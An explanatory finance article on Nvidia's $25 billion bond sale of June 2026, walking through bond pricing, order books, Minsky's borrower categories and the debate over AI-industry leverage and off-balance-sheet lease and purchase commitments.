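# Nvidia's June 2026 bond sale and the debate over an AI debt bubble

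## How a bond sale works and what a debt bubble is

Nvidia designs the chips that much of the artificial intelligence industry runs on, and it is one of the most profitable companies in the world. In June 2026 it sold $25 billion of bonds, for which investors placed about $85 billion in orders. Although Nvidia's own ability to repay is hardly in question, the sale started an argument among financial commentators about whether the industry was taking on debts it would not be able to pay back.

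The worry makes more sense given where Nvidia's income comes from. Its customers buy chips as part of their capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. If they borrow to do so, Nvidia's profits depend partly on their debts and are not independent evidence that those debts are safe. The economist Hyman Minsky held a general version of this view. *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (Minsky, 1992) starts from a simplified model in which total profits in an economy equal total investment, so borrowers can meet their debts only while investment continues. The model overstates the point, because real companies also sell to people who are not investing. But it explains why commentators treat borrowing by a strong company as a clue about its whole industry.

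### How a bond sale runs

A bond is a loan that the lender can sell to someone else. The borrower pays interest on set dates and repays the principal, the sum it borrowed, at the end. Bonds with an investment-grade rating (BBB- or Baa3 or better, which many pension funds and insurers require) usually sell within a single day. *Demand Elasticity in the Primary Market for Corporate Bonds* (Hotchkiss, Wang and Zhao, 2026) covers 2,955 such sales between October 2019 and December 2023, and the routine hardly varies from one sale to the next.

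In the morning the banks running the sale announce an indicative spread, called "initial price talk". The spread is the extra yield a bond pays over a US government bond of the same length, measured in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). ICMA (2015), a trade association for the international bond market, distinguishes initial price talk from formal price guidance because the banks may still move it in either direction. Investors place orders over the next few hours, and the total is the order book. If the book is large, the banks lower, or "tighten", the spread, and some investors then drop out or ask for less. The banks set the final size, sometimes larger than planned, fix the price and allocate the bonds. If orders exceed the bonds available, the banks can choose their buyers, and they tend to favour investors who will hold the bonds.

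Suppose an invented company, Larch, wants to borrow $2 billion. It splits the sale into two tranches, parts with their own repayment dates and interest rates. The tranches are $1 billion each, one repaid after five years and the other after ten. Ten-year government bonds yield 4%. The banks open the ten-year tranche at a spread of 120 basis points over that, a yield of 5.2%, and orders for the two tranches together reach $9 billion. The banks then cut both spreads by 25 basis points, which saves Larch $5 million a year in interest. The ten-year tranche now yields 4.95%, and the order book shrinks to $7 billion. Larch's cover ratio, the order book divided by the amount of bonds sold, is 3.5.

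A cover ratio of 3.5 is ordinary. In the sales that Hotchkiss and colleagues studied, orders peaked on average at 4.4 times the bonds on offer. The average spread then fell from 159 to 134 basis points, and the average order book from $3.4 billion to $2.8 billion. Banks deliberately open with a wide spread so that orders exceed supply. Cover ratios were exceptionally high during the Covid-19 crisis, even though investors were nervous and borrowers had to sell their bonds unusually cheaply. Hotchkiss and colleagues attribute this to banks wanting a bigger cushion in case orders fell away. A large order book is therefore decent evidence that the price was attractive on the day, but weak evidence about what the borrower will earn over the next ten years.

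### Why profitable companies borrow

What a company can spend without outside money depends on its free cash flow:

free cash flow = operating cash flow − capital expenditure

A second invented company, Alder, runs a cloud computing business. Last year it collected $60 billion in cash from its operations and spent $40 billion on data centres and chips, which left free cash flow of $20 billion. This year operating cash flow rises to $70 billion, but Alder expects demand for AI to surge and spends $100 billion, so free cash flow falls to minus $30 billion. Alder may still report a healthy profit, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over the years it is used, while Alder has to pay builders and chip suppliers now.

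Alder can cover the gap by using savings, selling new shares or borrowing. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, gives reasons why the real companies lean towards debt. AI share prices are volatile and new shares dilute existing owners, whereas debt spreads the cost over time and its term can match the long life of the assets. That last argument is weaker for equipment, because chips do not last as long as buildings, and by the bulletin's rule of thumb equipment makes up about three quarters of the cost of a new data centre. 9fin, a news service for debt markets, reported in autumn 2025 that technology companies with tens of billions of dollars in cash still found public bonds a cheap way to pay for construction.

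Lenders usually judge the result by gross leverage, which is total debt divided by a year's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA). If Alder's debt goes from $40 billion to $70 billion and its EBITDA is $80 billion, its gross leverage rises from 0.5 to about 0.9, a level that would worry few lenders.

The real figures look similar for the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres (chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and, in many counts, Oracle). Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, calculated that their debt had grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024 and their EBITDA by $323 billion. That is a modest ratio of about $1.13 of new debt for each new dollar of yearly earnings.

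But EBITDA excludes capital expenditure, which is growing fast. Brill also expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to bottom out at about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029. That forecast assumes that spending will slow while income keeps rising, which sceptics dispute. Brill manages bonds for the investment firm Invesco, whose portfolios may hold this debt. Gross leverage also excludes obligations outside a company's balance sheet, which BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (March 2026) calls "shadow borrowing".

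### When a boom in debt is a bubble

A debt bubble is a lending boom based on expected income that the funded assets will not earn, leaving many borrowers unable to repay or refinance (replace old debt with new). If Alder's new data centres fill with paying customers, its lenders get their money back and the debt was sound, however large. Even if the data centres stand half empty, its lenders still get paid as long as Alder's older businesses can cover the interest, though its shareholders have made a bad investment. In a bubble, the income falls short at many companies that have no other way to pay.

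The amount of borrowing therefore cannot show on its own whether AI debt is a bubble. In January 2026 Aldasoro and colleagues put US spending on data centres and chip factories at about 1% of GDP, half the size of the rise in technology investment in the 1990s and less than a fifth of Japan's commercial property boom of the 1980s. They judged the risks to financial stability moderate. By July another BIS economist, Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, had ranked the AI build-out among the largest technology-driven investment booms in US history, according to PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust*. Whatever the size of the boom, the debts are sound if borrowers earn enough to repay them. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) likewise argues that the boom's value depends on whether investment produces durable cash flows after depreciation, energy costs and competition.

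The usefulness of AI does not settle the question either. PIMCO, a large bond investor, points to railways and telecoms, which changed the world but left many of their investors with poor returns. Rungcharoenkitkul's paper describes how this can happen without anyone being foolish. Companies compete for a few dominant positions, so each has reason to invest early and heavily, and together they build more than the market will pay for.

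A share-price bubble is different from a debt bubble, although the two often occur together. *Bubbles, Financial Crises, and Systemic Risk*, by Brunnermeier and Oehmke, uses "bubble" to mean large and sustained mispricing of an asset. When overpriced shares fall, their owners are poorer, but the company never promised them a fixed payment. A borrower that misses a payment can end up in bankruptcy, and its lenders may then have trouble paying their own creditors. The paper contrasts the technology share crash of 2000, which destroyed a great deal of wealth but did fairly little harm to the wider economy, with the collapse of the US housing bubble, which a credit boom had fed. A small part of a market can also trigger a crisis, as with the subprime loans where the mortgage trouble began, which were only about 4% of all mortgages. The strength of the biggest AI borrowers therefore does not fully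 answer the worry about AI debt, since the first failures would come from weaker ones.

A debt bubble is also harder to see than a stock bubble while it grows. A share price has no ceiling, but a bond pays back at most what the borrower promised, so when lenders are too optimistic, they accept spreads that are too thin for the risk. Aldasoro and colleagues found a possible case in private credit, which consists of loans that investment funds negotiate directly with borrowers. AI-related companies paid an average spread of 6.2 percentage points, and companies in other sectors paid 6.1. Lenders were treating AI as an average risk while shareholders were pricing in extraordinary profits. Aldasoro and colleagues concluded that either the lenders were underestimating the risk or the shareholders were overestimating the income.

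Minsky also left an outline of how such booms unfold. Kindleberger's *Manias, Panics and Crashes*, a history of financial crises first published in 1978, made the outline famous, and economists now usually divide it into five stages:

- **Displacement.** An outside shock, often a new technology, improves the prospects for profit in at least one part of the economy.
- **Boom.** Credit expands, and investment and asset prices rise with it.
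- **Euphoria.** Investors buy at prices they suspect are too high, because they expect to sell to somebody else for more.
- **Profit-taking.** Better-informed investors sell, and for a while newcomers buy from them.
- **Panic.** Prices fall fast, lenders pull back, and borrowers sell assets to meet their debts, which pushes prices down further.

Kindleberger observes that in a boom, borrowers' debts can look smaller relative to their wealth even as they borrow more, because their assets are rising in price. This bears on the modest leverage figures above, since gross leverage can also look low when a boom is raising earnings. A low ratio during a boom is reassuring only if earnings would hold up after it ends.

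The stages are much easier to identify afterwards than at the time. Brunnermeier and Oehmke note that a real innovation can justify the first rise in prices, and that no economic model yet reproduces all of Minsky's account. Placing AI in the "boom" or "euphoria" stage requires a judgement about future income, and the list of stages is not much help in making it.

### Minsky's three kinds of borrower

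Minsky's way of sorting borrowers is more practical because it compares their cash with their debt payments. A hedge borrower (the term is unrelated to hedge funds) can pay both interest and principal from the cash its operations bring in. A speculative borrower can pay the interest but has to replace maturing debt with new debt. A Ponzi borrower cannot pay even the interest without borrowing more or selling assets. Minsky argued that long periods of prosperity move an economy from hedge finance towards speculative and Ponzi finance, until a rise in interest rates or a fall in income forces borrowers to sell assets.

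The evidence for that drift is mixed. Davis, de Souza and Hernandez (2017), in *An empirical analysis of Minsky regimes in the US economy*, sorted listed US companies outside finance into Minsky's categories for 1970 to 2014. The share of Ponzi companies rose markedly over the period, mostly among small companies, which fits Minsky's idea of a slow slide into fragility. But economic downturns made almost no difference to a company's chance of being in the Ponzi category, which does not fit the version of his theory in which each business cycle ends in a debt crisis.

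The scheme is difficult to apply to a company in the middle of a building programme, which matters a good deal for AI. Alder had $70 billion of operating cash flow after paying $2 billion of interest, so it had $72 billion before paying lenders anything. Suppose that $5 billion of principal also falls due this year. Davis and colleagues compare operating cash with interest and principal, without deducting new capital expenditure. By that measure, Alder has $72 billion to meet $7 billion of payments, which makes it a very comfortable hedge borrower.

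Schroeder (2005), in *Evolution Through the Minskian Regimes*, building on work by the economist Duncan Foley, puts capital expenditure into the sum:

profit + new borrowing = investment + debt service

Debt service means interest plus the principal due. If operating cash is used in place of profit, Alder needs $107 billion and has $72 billion, so it must borrow $35 billion. Its cash covers its debt service but not its building costs as well, which makes it a speculative borrower. Schroeder is not alarmed by this and calls it "common behavior for a growing enterprise". A harsher critic could deduct the building costs first, find nothing left for interest, and call Alder a Ponzi borrower. Neither paper does this, but people who treat negative free cash flow as proof of distress in effect do.

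The fair count depends on whether Alder can stop building. If it can cancel next year's data centres and rely on income from the existing ones, cash before capital expenditure is the right figure, and its lenders are safe. If it has signed long contracts for chips and power, or must replace its chips every few years to keep its customers, part of that $100 billion is as compulsory as interest payments. Davis and colleagues add depreciation back to a company's cash because no money leaves the company when an asset loses value, but this is generous to a business whose main equipment soon becomes outdated.

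Measuring cash flow after capital expenditure can mislead in the other direction, by making a borrower look safer than it is. Schroeder applied the method to whole economies, using average rates of profit and investment. Thailand was classified as hedge in 1997 and 1998, during its financial crisis, because investment had fallen so sharply that profits exceeded it. An AI company's free cash flow could improve in the same way if it stopped building because its customers had left.

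## Nvidia's $25 billion bond sale of June 2026

When Nvidia came to the bond market on Monday 15 June 2026, it was about as safe a hedge borrower, in Minsky's sense, as lenders are likely to find. Its free cash flow in the latest quarter was $48.6 billion, nearly double the $25 billion it was about to borrow. Its last bond sale, in June 2021, raised $5 billion. Azhar, Bautzer and Kachwala (2026) reported for Reuters that the company gave little notice and the sale surprised investors (*Nvidia to raise $25 billion in first corporate bond sale*).

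### The seven tranches

Nvidia's *Pricing Term Sheet* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, lists seven tranches with maturities from two to 30 years. The last column below shows each tranche's size multiplied by its coupon, the fixed yearly interest rate.

| Repayment | Amount | Coupon | Yield | Spread (basis points) | Yearly interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | $3.5bn | 4.250% | 4.273% | 20 | $149m |
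| June 2029 | $3.5bn | 4.350% | 4.367% | 25 | $152m |
| June 2031 | $4.0bn | 4.500% | 4.543% | 35 | $180m |
| June 2033 | $3.5bn | 4.750% | 4.776% | 45 | $166m |
| June 2036 | $4.0bn | 4.950% | 4.973% | 50 | $198m |
| June 2046 | $3.0bn | 5.550% | 5.581% | 60 | $167m |
| June 2056 | $3.5bn | 5.625% | 5.628% | 65 | $197m |
| Total or average | $25.0bn | 4.83% | 4.86% | 42.5 | $1,209m |

The yields are slightly above the coupons because buyers paid slightly less than face value. The government bond matching the ten-year tranche yielded 4.473%, and the spread of 50 basis points brought Nvidia's yield to 4.973%. At the average spread of 42.5 basis points, Nvidia pays about $106 million a year more than the US government would have paid to borrow the same sums.

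Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan and Morgan Stanley ran the sale, with Citigroup and HSBC in junior roles. Nvidia received $24.917 billion before its own expenses, $83 million less than the bonds' $25 billion face value. About $36 million of that gap comes from selling the bonds below face value. The other $47 million is presumably the banks' fee, a little under 0.2% of the total. The sale closed three days later, according to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2026) of 18 June.

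No particular asset backs the bonds, so holders rely on Nvidia's general ability to pay. The term sheet lists expected ratings of Aa1 from Moody's, one step below its top grade, and AA from S&P, two steps below its top grade.

Nvidia may repay the bonds early, but until shortly before each one matures, it must pay holders the greater of the face value and the present value of the remaining payments. Those payments are discounted at the government bond yield plus 5 or 10 basis points. If interest rates fall, most of the benefit of refinancing would therefore go to the bondholders. Nvidia has in effect fixed its borrowing costs for up to three decades.

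### How the terms moved during the day

Nvidia set out to raise $20 billion and raised $25 billion, according to one of the unnamed people who spoke to Azhar and colleagues. Spreads tightened as orders came in. The ten-year spread fell from 75 basis points to about 50, according to 金融界's *英伟达五年来首次发债* (2026), a Chinese report that relays the *Financial Times*. The 30-year spread fell from about 90 basis points to 65, according to WinBuzzer's *Nvidia Bond Sale Tests AI Debt Demand as Orders Hit $85B* (2026). Cabili's *Nvidia is joining the AI borrowing frenzy* (2026) reported the same 30-year starting level before the banks set the price. The final spreads match Nvidia's term sheet, but the starting spreads come only from press reports of early market talk.

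A cut of 25 basis points on those two tranches, which total $7.5 billion, saves Nvidia about $19 million a year. The cut matches the average in the sales that Hotchkiss and colleagues studied, but it was proportionally larger, reducing Nvidia's ten-year spread by a third.

Market conditions also helped Nvidia. Mealha (2026), in *Nvidia raises over €21.5bn in first bond sale since 2021*, noted that a framework deal between the United States and Iran had steadied credit markets. Investment-grade spreads were at their narrowest since early February, before the Iran war began. Some of Nvidia's good price therefore came from conditions that would have helped any sound borrower that week.

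One of Reuters's sources added that Nvidia capped the sale at $25 billion to keep its spreads low. If that is right, Nvidia could have borrowed more at a somewhat higher interest rate but chose not to. A company short of cash would probably have taken the money, so the cap is better evidence about Nvidia's need to borrow than the size of the order book is.

### What $85 billion of orders measures

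Headlines about the sale concentrated on the $85 billion that investors asked to buy. Set against the final size, the cover ratio is:

85 ÷ 25 = 3.4

Set against the $20 billion that Nvidia first sought, it is:

85 ÷ 20 = 4.25

The higher figure measures demand when the banks decided to enlarge the sale, and the lower one measures the dollars of orders for each dollar of bonds Nvidia sold. Neither is remarkable beside the average peak of 4.4 that Hotchkiss and colleagues found. The comparison is a little unfair to Nvidia, because its sale was many times larger than the typical one in their study but drew on the same bond buyers. Still, the dollar amount stands out more than the ratio, and coverage that treats the ratio as a sign of a frenzy reads too much into it.

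The $85 billion figure also comes from a single person, who spoke to Reuters anonymously because the plan was still private. It describes peak demand. Mealha wrote that orders reached "as high as" $85 billion, and TechRepublic's *Nvidia Eyes $20B Debt Sale as AI Cash Flow Soars* (2026) also gives that level as the peak. Some investors normally withdraw their orders when the spread tightens. For example, an insurer that wanted at least 60 basis points on Nvidia's ten-year bonds would have ordered when the banks were discussing 75 and withdrawn at 50. If Nvidia's order book shrank by the same proportion as the average one in the Hotchkiss study, about $70 billion of orders remained at the final price, a cover ratio of 2.8.

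Even the orders that remain can overstate what investors want. Suppose a pension fund would like $30 million of the ten-year bonds. It expects heavy demand, and guesses that the banks will give each buyer about 30% of its order. So it asks for $100 million. The general rule is:

order = amount wanted ÷ share of the order the investor expects to receive

If every investor had reasoned this way and correctly expected to receive 25/85 of its order, or about 29%, real demand of $25 billion would have produced $85 billion of orders. There is no reason to think this extreme case describes what happened on 15 June, but the order book would look the same whether investors wanted $25 billion of bonds or $85 billion. Padding also encourages more padding, because the more investors expect others to order, the more each has to ask for.

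Two risks limit how much investors inflate their orders. If other buyers drop out and the banks fill 60% of the pension fund's $100 million order, the fund ends up with $60 million of bonds, twice what it wanted. The banks also choose who gets the bonds, so they can give less to a client whose order looks inflated.

Orders were probably also larger because Nvidia rarely borrows. Before June it had only $8.5 billion of bonds outstanding, so funds that wanted to lend to it had few to buy. Lauren Wagandt, a portfolio manager at T. Rowe Price, pointed to both the company's unusual credit quality and its infrequent bond sales, according to WinBuzzer. The site itself attributed demand as much to Nvidia's balance sheet as to the growth of AI.

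The price is better evidence than the order book because investors committed money at that price. They lent Nvidia $25 billion at an average of 42.5 basis points above government bond yields, which means they thought default very unlikely. But that is a judgement about Nvidia, and someone who expected AI spending to collapse could still rationally have bought the bonds, since Nvidia needs only a small fraction of its current income to repay them.

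### Nvidia's cash, debts and interest bill

Press reports credited Nvidia with anything from $13.2 billion to $62.6 billion of cash. The differences are mostly about what counts as cash. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to 26 April, lists three kinds of holding that it could in principle turn into money:

| Holding at 26 April 2026 | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and cash equivalents | $13.2bn | $13.2bn |
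| Marketable debt securities | $37.1bn | $50.3bn |
| Marketable shares | $30.2bn | $80.6bn |

Reuters used the first line, which consists mainly of money-market funds and leaves out $21 billion of US government bonds that Nvidia could easily sell. WinBuzzer used the second total. Axios' *AI debt boom ramps up with Nvidia bond sale* (2026) describes $62.6 billion as "cash and cash equivalents", but that is the total of all three lines at the end of January, including shares.

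The $50.3 billion is the most sensible measure of Nvidia's readily available money. Share prices can fall sharply, and Nvidia was temporarily restricted from selling $27.4 billion of the listed shares it held. The shares were largely stakes in companies in its own industry, so their value might well drop just when Nvidia needed the money.

Before the sale, Nvidia owed $8.5 billion on older bonds and could have repaid them almost six times over. The sale raised its total bond debt to $33.5 billion. Its operating income in its last full financial year was $137.3 billion, so its gross leverage (debt divided by earnings) after the sale was below 0.25, even before adding depreciation back to earnings.

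The interest is smaller still in relation to income. Free cash flow was $48.554 billion in the quarter to 26 April, up from $34.902 billion in the quarter before, according to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2026) of 20 May. Four quarters at the latest rate would bring in $194 billion:

1.209 ÷ 194 = 0.6%

Interest on the new bonds therefore takes a little over two days of Nvidia's free cash flow each year. However, the quarter's free cash flow was inflated because Nvidia made no federal income tax payments in it. Subtracting the $8 billion increase in unpaid taxes lowers the annual rate to about $162 billion, and the interest is 0.7% of that. The older bonds add about $243 million a year in interest, bringing the total to $1.45 billion, or 0.9%. Nvidia's interest income was higher, at $540 million in the quarter, or nearly $2.2 billion a year.

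The coupons are fixed for up to 30 years, but Nvidia's income could fall if the AI boom ends. If free cash flow fell by 90% from the lower estimate, to about $16 billion a year, interest would take roughly 9% of it. The heaviest year for repayments is 2031, when $5.25 billion of old and new bonds falls due. Nvidia could also cover that from the remaining cash flow if it were willing to cut its buybacks and dividends. Its bonds are safe unless its business nearly disappears, although this calculation leaves out its other commitments, including the guarantees it later gave on customers' debts.

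### Why Nvidia borrowed without needing to

Nvidia said it would use the proceeds for "general corporate purposes, including the repayment and refinancing of outstanding ..." and a spokesperson repeated this to Reuters. Such wording is routine and rules out almost no use of the money. WinBuzzer pointed out that the bond documents do not tie the money to any AI project, supplier payment or buyback, and TechRepublic noted that Nvidia had not disclosed how much would go towards refinancing. All more specific claims come from unnamed people close to the sale or from outside analysts.

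Nvidia's older bonds totaled $8.5 billion, about a third of the amount raised, and only $1 billion of that was due in 2026. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's first bond sale since 2021 seeks $20bn+*, was therefore wrong to take the official wording to mean that most of the money would replace old debt.

Nvidia also had good financial reasons not to redeem the remaining $7.5 billion early. It was paying 1.55% on a bond due in June 2028, while the new bond due in the same month costs it 4.25%. Replacing the old bond with the new one would add about $34 million a year in interest. Interest rates had risen since Nvidia issued its old bonds, so the market valued them at about 87 cents on the dollar, but redeeming them early would cost at least their full face value. Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) for the period to 26 July shows $32.4 billion of long-term debt. This equals the new bonds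 plus the old long-term ones, so Nvidia had not retired any of the long-term ones early.

Robert Schiffman of Bloomberg Intelligence offered a different explanation, Mealha reported. He said inexpensive long-dated debt lowers Nvidia's weighted average cost of capital, the blended return it has to offer lenders and shareholders, and helps pay for its AI investments without endangering its AA rating. Debt does lower this cost, because lenders accept lower returns than shareholders do, but $25 billion is only half of one per cent of the company's market value of about $5.14 trillion. If shareholders expect 10% a year and lenders 5%, replacing $25 billion of share capital with debt lowers the blended cost by about 0.02 percentage points.

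Nvidia paid more than twice the interest rates it had locked in for similar periods in 2021, but only slightly more than the US government pays to borrow. The second comparison matters more for a company that can keep the proceeds in government bonds. If Nvidia had put the $25 billion into government bonds of matching maturities, holding that extra reserve would have cost it the spread of $106 million a year, or around five hours of free cash flow. At that price, a company might reasonably borrow as a precaution, even with no immediate use for the money. The sale was not especially long-dated, with about $11 billion falling due within five years and only $6.5 billion after more than ten.

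One source told Azhar and colleagues that the main reason for the sale was to establish a liquid benchmark for Nvidia's cost of credit, meaning a set of bonds large enough to trade often, so that their prices show what lenders currently charge the company. Nvidia's seven older bonds were a poor guide because each was between $0.5 billion and $2 billion and all of them carried coupons from a period of lower interest rates. The new bonds provide prices at maturities of two, three, five, seven, ten, 20 and 30 years, in tranches of similar size, which is how a company would probably design a sale for this purpose. Bankers can use those prices when Nvidia next borrows, as can anyone who needs to value its financial commitments.

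金融界 also attributes the benchmark motive to people close to the deal, but they may be the same people, so this is hardly independent confirmation. These people also have an interest in presenting the sale as prudent financial management. The motive better explains why Nvidia borrowed and spread the maturities evenly than why it borrowed as much as it did. If Nvidia had borrowed half as much in the same seven tranches, the bonds would still have averaged $1.8 billion each.

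Nvidia may have borrowed as much as $25 billion because it needed more financial flexibility. Very little of that need came from building. Axios put Nvidia's expected capital expenditure for the year at $7.95 billion, compared with $770 billion for the hyperscalers. Nvidia was spending mainly on payouts to shareholders and stakes in other companies.

Less than a month before the sale, Nvidia had added $80 billion to the $38.5 billion of buybacks its board had already authorised, and raised its quarterly dividend from one cent to 25 cents a share. With 24.2 billion shares, the new dividend costs about $24 billion a year, almost as much as the bond sale raised. Nvidia had also put $30 billion into OpenAI's latest funding round and $5 billion into Intel, and pledged up to $10 billion to Anthropic, according to Mealha. Its April accounts show another $27 billion of investments that it expected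 to make by the end of January 2027. It had also promised suppliers $119 billion, which it should recover as it sells the chips.

On the April figures, Nvidia could have paid for all of this without borrowing. Three more quarters of buybacks at the same pace would cost $58 billion, the new dividend $18 billion and the investments $27 billion, for a total of $103 billion. Three quarters of free cash flow would bring in $122 billion, even at the lower, tax-adjusted rate. That would leave $19 billion, a much thinner margin than the headline figures suggest.

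Nvidia ended up spending faster than that. In the quarter that included the sale, it returned about $26 billion to shareholders, according to Nvidia (2026), a little more than it had borrowed. Its July accounts imply that it also spent at least $15 billion on shares in other companies. Its cash and marketable debt securities rose by only $6.3 billion, from $50.3 billion to $56.6 billion, even though the bonds brought in $24.9 billion. If Nvidia had not borrowed and had done everything else the same, these holdings would have fallen by almost $19 billion, to about $32 billion.

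This is good evidence that Nvidia used the proceeds, whatever its original motive. It does not show that they went on buybacks, because a company's money is interchangeable and Nvidia could have bought back fewer shares. But Nvidia has since shown a clear preference for returning cash to shareholders. Management said in the autumn that it meant to return all excess free cash flow to them, after strategic uses, and the board authorised another $150 billion of buybacks, according to AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*.

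Timing explains part of the drain on Nvidia's cash. The company had scheduled two federal tax payments for the quarter of the sale, after making none in the previous quarter. Customers also paid more slowly or bought more on credit, and the amount they owed Nvidia rose from $40.7 billion in April to $63.1 billion in July. Over those months, Nvidia extended $22.4 billion in additional credit to its customers, almost as much as it borrowed in the bond sale.

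## ZeroHedge on rising leverage and debt kept off balance sheets

ZeroHedge, a financial blog with a reputation for gloom, published an article on the sale on 15 June 2026 under its house pseudonym, Tyler Durden, with a headline that predates the increase to $25 billion. The writer treated the sale as one more sign of overborrowing across the AI industry, and Nvidia's own finances were a minor part of the argument. AI-linked debt issued in 2026 had reached $236 billion, up 357% on a year earlier, and Morgan Stanley expected $570 billion by year-end. The hyperscalers' gross leverage had doubled from 0.9 to 1.8 since the third quarter of 2025. About $1 trillion of purchase commitments and $800 billion of lease commitments were not included in reported debt. The companies did so much business with one another that one customer's trouble could spread to several of them.

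Most of these numbers come from Morgan Stanley. ZeroHedge's preceding article was about the $1.8 trillion of commitments, which it called a "time bomb". *AI版次贷危机的味道？*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, used the same image and figures, and credited the figures to Morgan Stanley's research. The English version, GMT8 Press' *The taste of an AI version of the subprime mortgage crisis?*, mistranslated Goldman Sachs' forecast of hyperscaler capital expenditure in 2027 as $11 trillion to $14 trillion instead of $1.1 trillion to $1.4 trillion.

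Morgan Stanley's conclusion was less alarming than the headlines. Its analysts saw no imminent solvency crisis, but they worried that spending was outpacing income, that depreciation had yet to reduce profits, and that suppliers and private lenders were taking on debt that outsiders could not easily see. Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs ran Nvidia's bond sale and earn fees from such deals, so they have more reason to play down the danger than to exaggerate it.

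### The $236 billion of new debt

Cleveland Star's *Morgan Stanley sees AI debt issuance more than doubling* gives the estimate in close to its original form, with nearly $236 billion issued worldwide by 31 May and more than $570 billion expected for all of 2026. It describes the first figure as four times the level of a year before, though a rise of 357% would make it about 4.6 times. The early 2025 total was therefore about $52 billion to $59 billion, which is a very low base.

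The growth rate for the full year is much less dramatic. If "more than doubling" means between two and three times, companies issued $190 billion to $285 billion of AI debt in 2025, most of it after May. The 357% compares a busy spring with a quiet one. The $570 billion forecast also required no great acceleration:

236 ÷ 5 = $47 billion a month from January to May

(570 − 236) ÷ 7 = $48 billion a month from June to December

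Narrower counts also show borrowing rising. S&P found that US hyperscalers issued $115 billion directly in the first quarter of 2026, up from $70 billion in all of 2025, according to The DESK's *Ratings & Analysis*. BIS put the 2025 figure above $100 billion. Morgan Stanley's total is wider because it includes bonds that finance individual data centre projects. All of these figures are gross, so they do not subtract debt that companies repaid. No plausible correction would remove the increase, and ZeroHedge was right that companies were borrowing much more. Nvidia's $25 billion was about 4% of the year's expected total.

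### Did leverage double?

The leverage claim is less reliable. GMT8 Press reports that gross leverage rose from 0.9 to 1.8 in two quarters, but also that it was rising by about 0.3 a quarter. At that rate, it would reach only 1.5 in two quarters. Reaching 1.8 would take three quarters, and the third had not ended when the article appeared.

Morgan Stanley's figures are harder to reconcile with Brill's finding that the hyperscalers had added about $1.13 of debt for each new dollar of yearly EBITDA. If a group's debt starts below 1.13 times its EBITDA, adding debt at that ratio can bring its leverage closer to 1.13 but not above it. Morgan Stanley must therefore have been measuring something different from Brill.

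It may have used a broader definition of debt. In August, Morgan Stanley counted $770 billion of debt and lease obligations on the balance sheets of seven companies, including Nvidia and the chipmaker Broadcom, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). If the five hyperscalers owed all of that and had leverage of 1.8, their combined EBITDA would be:

770 ÷ 1.8 = $428 billion

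Subtracting the $323 billion of growth Brill found since the end of 2024 would leave a starting figure of about $105 billion, far too little for five of the world's most profitable companies. But *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can’t last forever* (Ma, 2026) cites a study in which the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found $1.35 trillion of debt on the five companies' books. Dividing that by 1.8 gives EBITDA of $750 billion, which is believable. The ratio of 1.8 could therefore be correct if debt is defined widely, though a narrow definition would give a ratio nearer to 1.

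Another possibility is that Morgan Stanley averaged the companies' ratios without weighting them by size. Oracle would then pull the result up. S&P expects Oracle's adjusted leverage to be in the mid-4s in its 2027 financial year, PPC Land reported. If the other four companies were each at 1.1, the simple average would be:

(4.5 + 4 × 1.1) ÷ 5 ≈ 1.8

This is only an illustration, because S&P's adjusted measure differs from Morgan Stanley's. But it shows that a sector average of 1.8 can come from four lightly indebted companies and one heavily indebted one.

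Morgan Stanley's more recent figure supports this reading. In August, another Wallstreetcn article, *天量资本开支的“来源”* (鲍, 2026), reported that the hyperscalers' net leverage averaged 0.5, compared with 0.8 for the technology sector and 1.8 for US companies outside finance. Net leverage is debt minus cash, divided by EBITDA. 鲍 added that the hyperscalers held more cash than debt. If so, their combined net leverage would be negative, and an average of 0.5 makes sense only if small, indebted Oracle counts as much as Microsoft or if the two statements define debt differently.

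On a like-for-like comparison, the August figure puts the hyperscalers' leverage well below that of ordinary US companies. It does not show that their leverage had fallen since June, because one ratio is net and the other is gross. The hyperscalers' leverage was rising quickly from a low level, but "doubled" probably overstates the change at most of them.

### How an obligation stays off the balance sheet

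ZeroHedge's other large number is better supported, because the companies disclose most of the commitments behind it in notes to their accounts. Morgan Stanley counted $982 billion of purchase commitments at the hyperscalers and Nvidia, and $822 billion of leases that had not begun, for a total of $1.804 trillion. GMT8 Press also includes $110 billion of unpaid bills for capital expenditure in the hidden total, but these are accounts payable, which already appear on the balance sheet as liabilities.

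A purchase commitment is a contract to buy something later, such as chips, memory or electricity. Suppose Alder, the invented cloud company from earlier, orders $10 billion of chips for delivery next year. It records no liability when it signs, unless it expects to lose money on the contract. When the chips arrive, Alder records a $10 billion asset and either pays from its cash or owes the supplier. The order adds to Alder's debt only if Alder borrows to pay for it.

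A data centre lease commits the tenant to years of rent, often before the landlord has finished the building. US accounting rules put the lease on the tenant's balance sheet only when the tenant takes control of the property. For many AI data centres, that is two or three years after signing, according to Moody's in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026). Moody's found that the five hyperscalers had $662 billion of leases signed but not yet begun at the end of 2025, up from $231 billion a year before. All of this will reach their balance sheets as the landlords deliver the buildings, Fortune (2026) noted.

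Some obligations can stay off the balance sheet even after the lease begins. The tenant counts rent for a renewal period only if renewal is "reasonably certain", which Moody's interprets as a probability above 70%. Few companies can be that sure about a data centre several years ahead, when they will also have to decide whether to refill it with new chips. Landlords and their lenders want protection against an early exit, so they often ask for a residual value guarantee, which requires a departing tenant to pay the difference if the building is worth less than an agreed amount. The tenant records an expected payment only once it becomes "probable".

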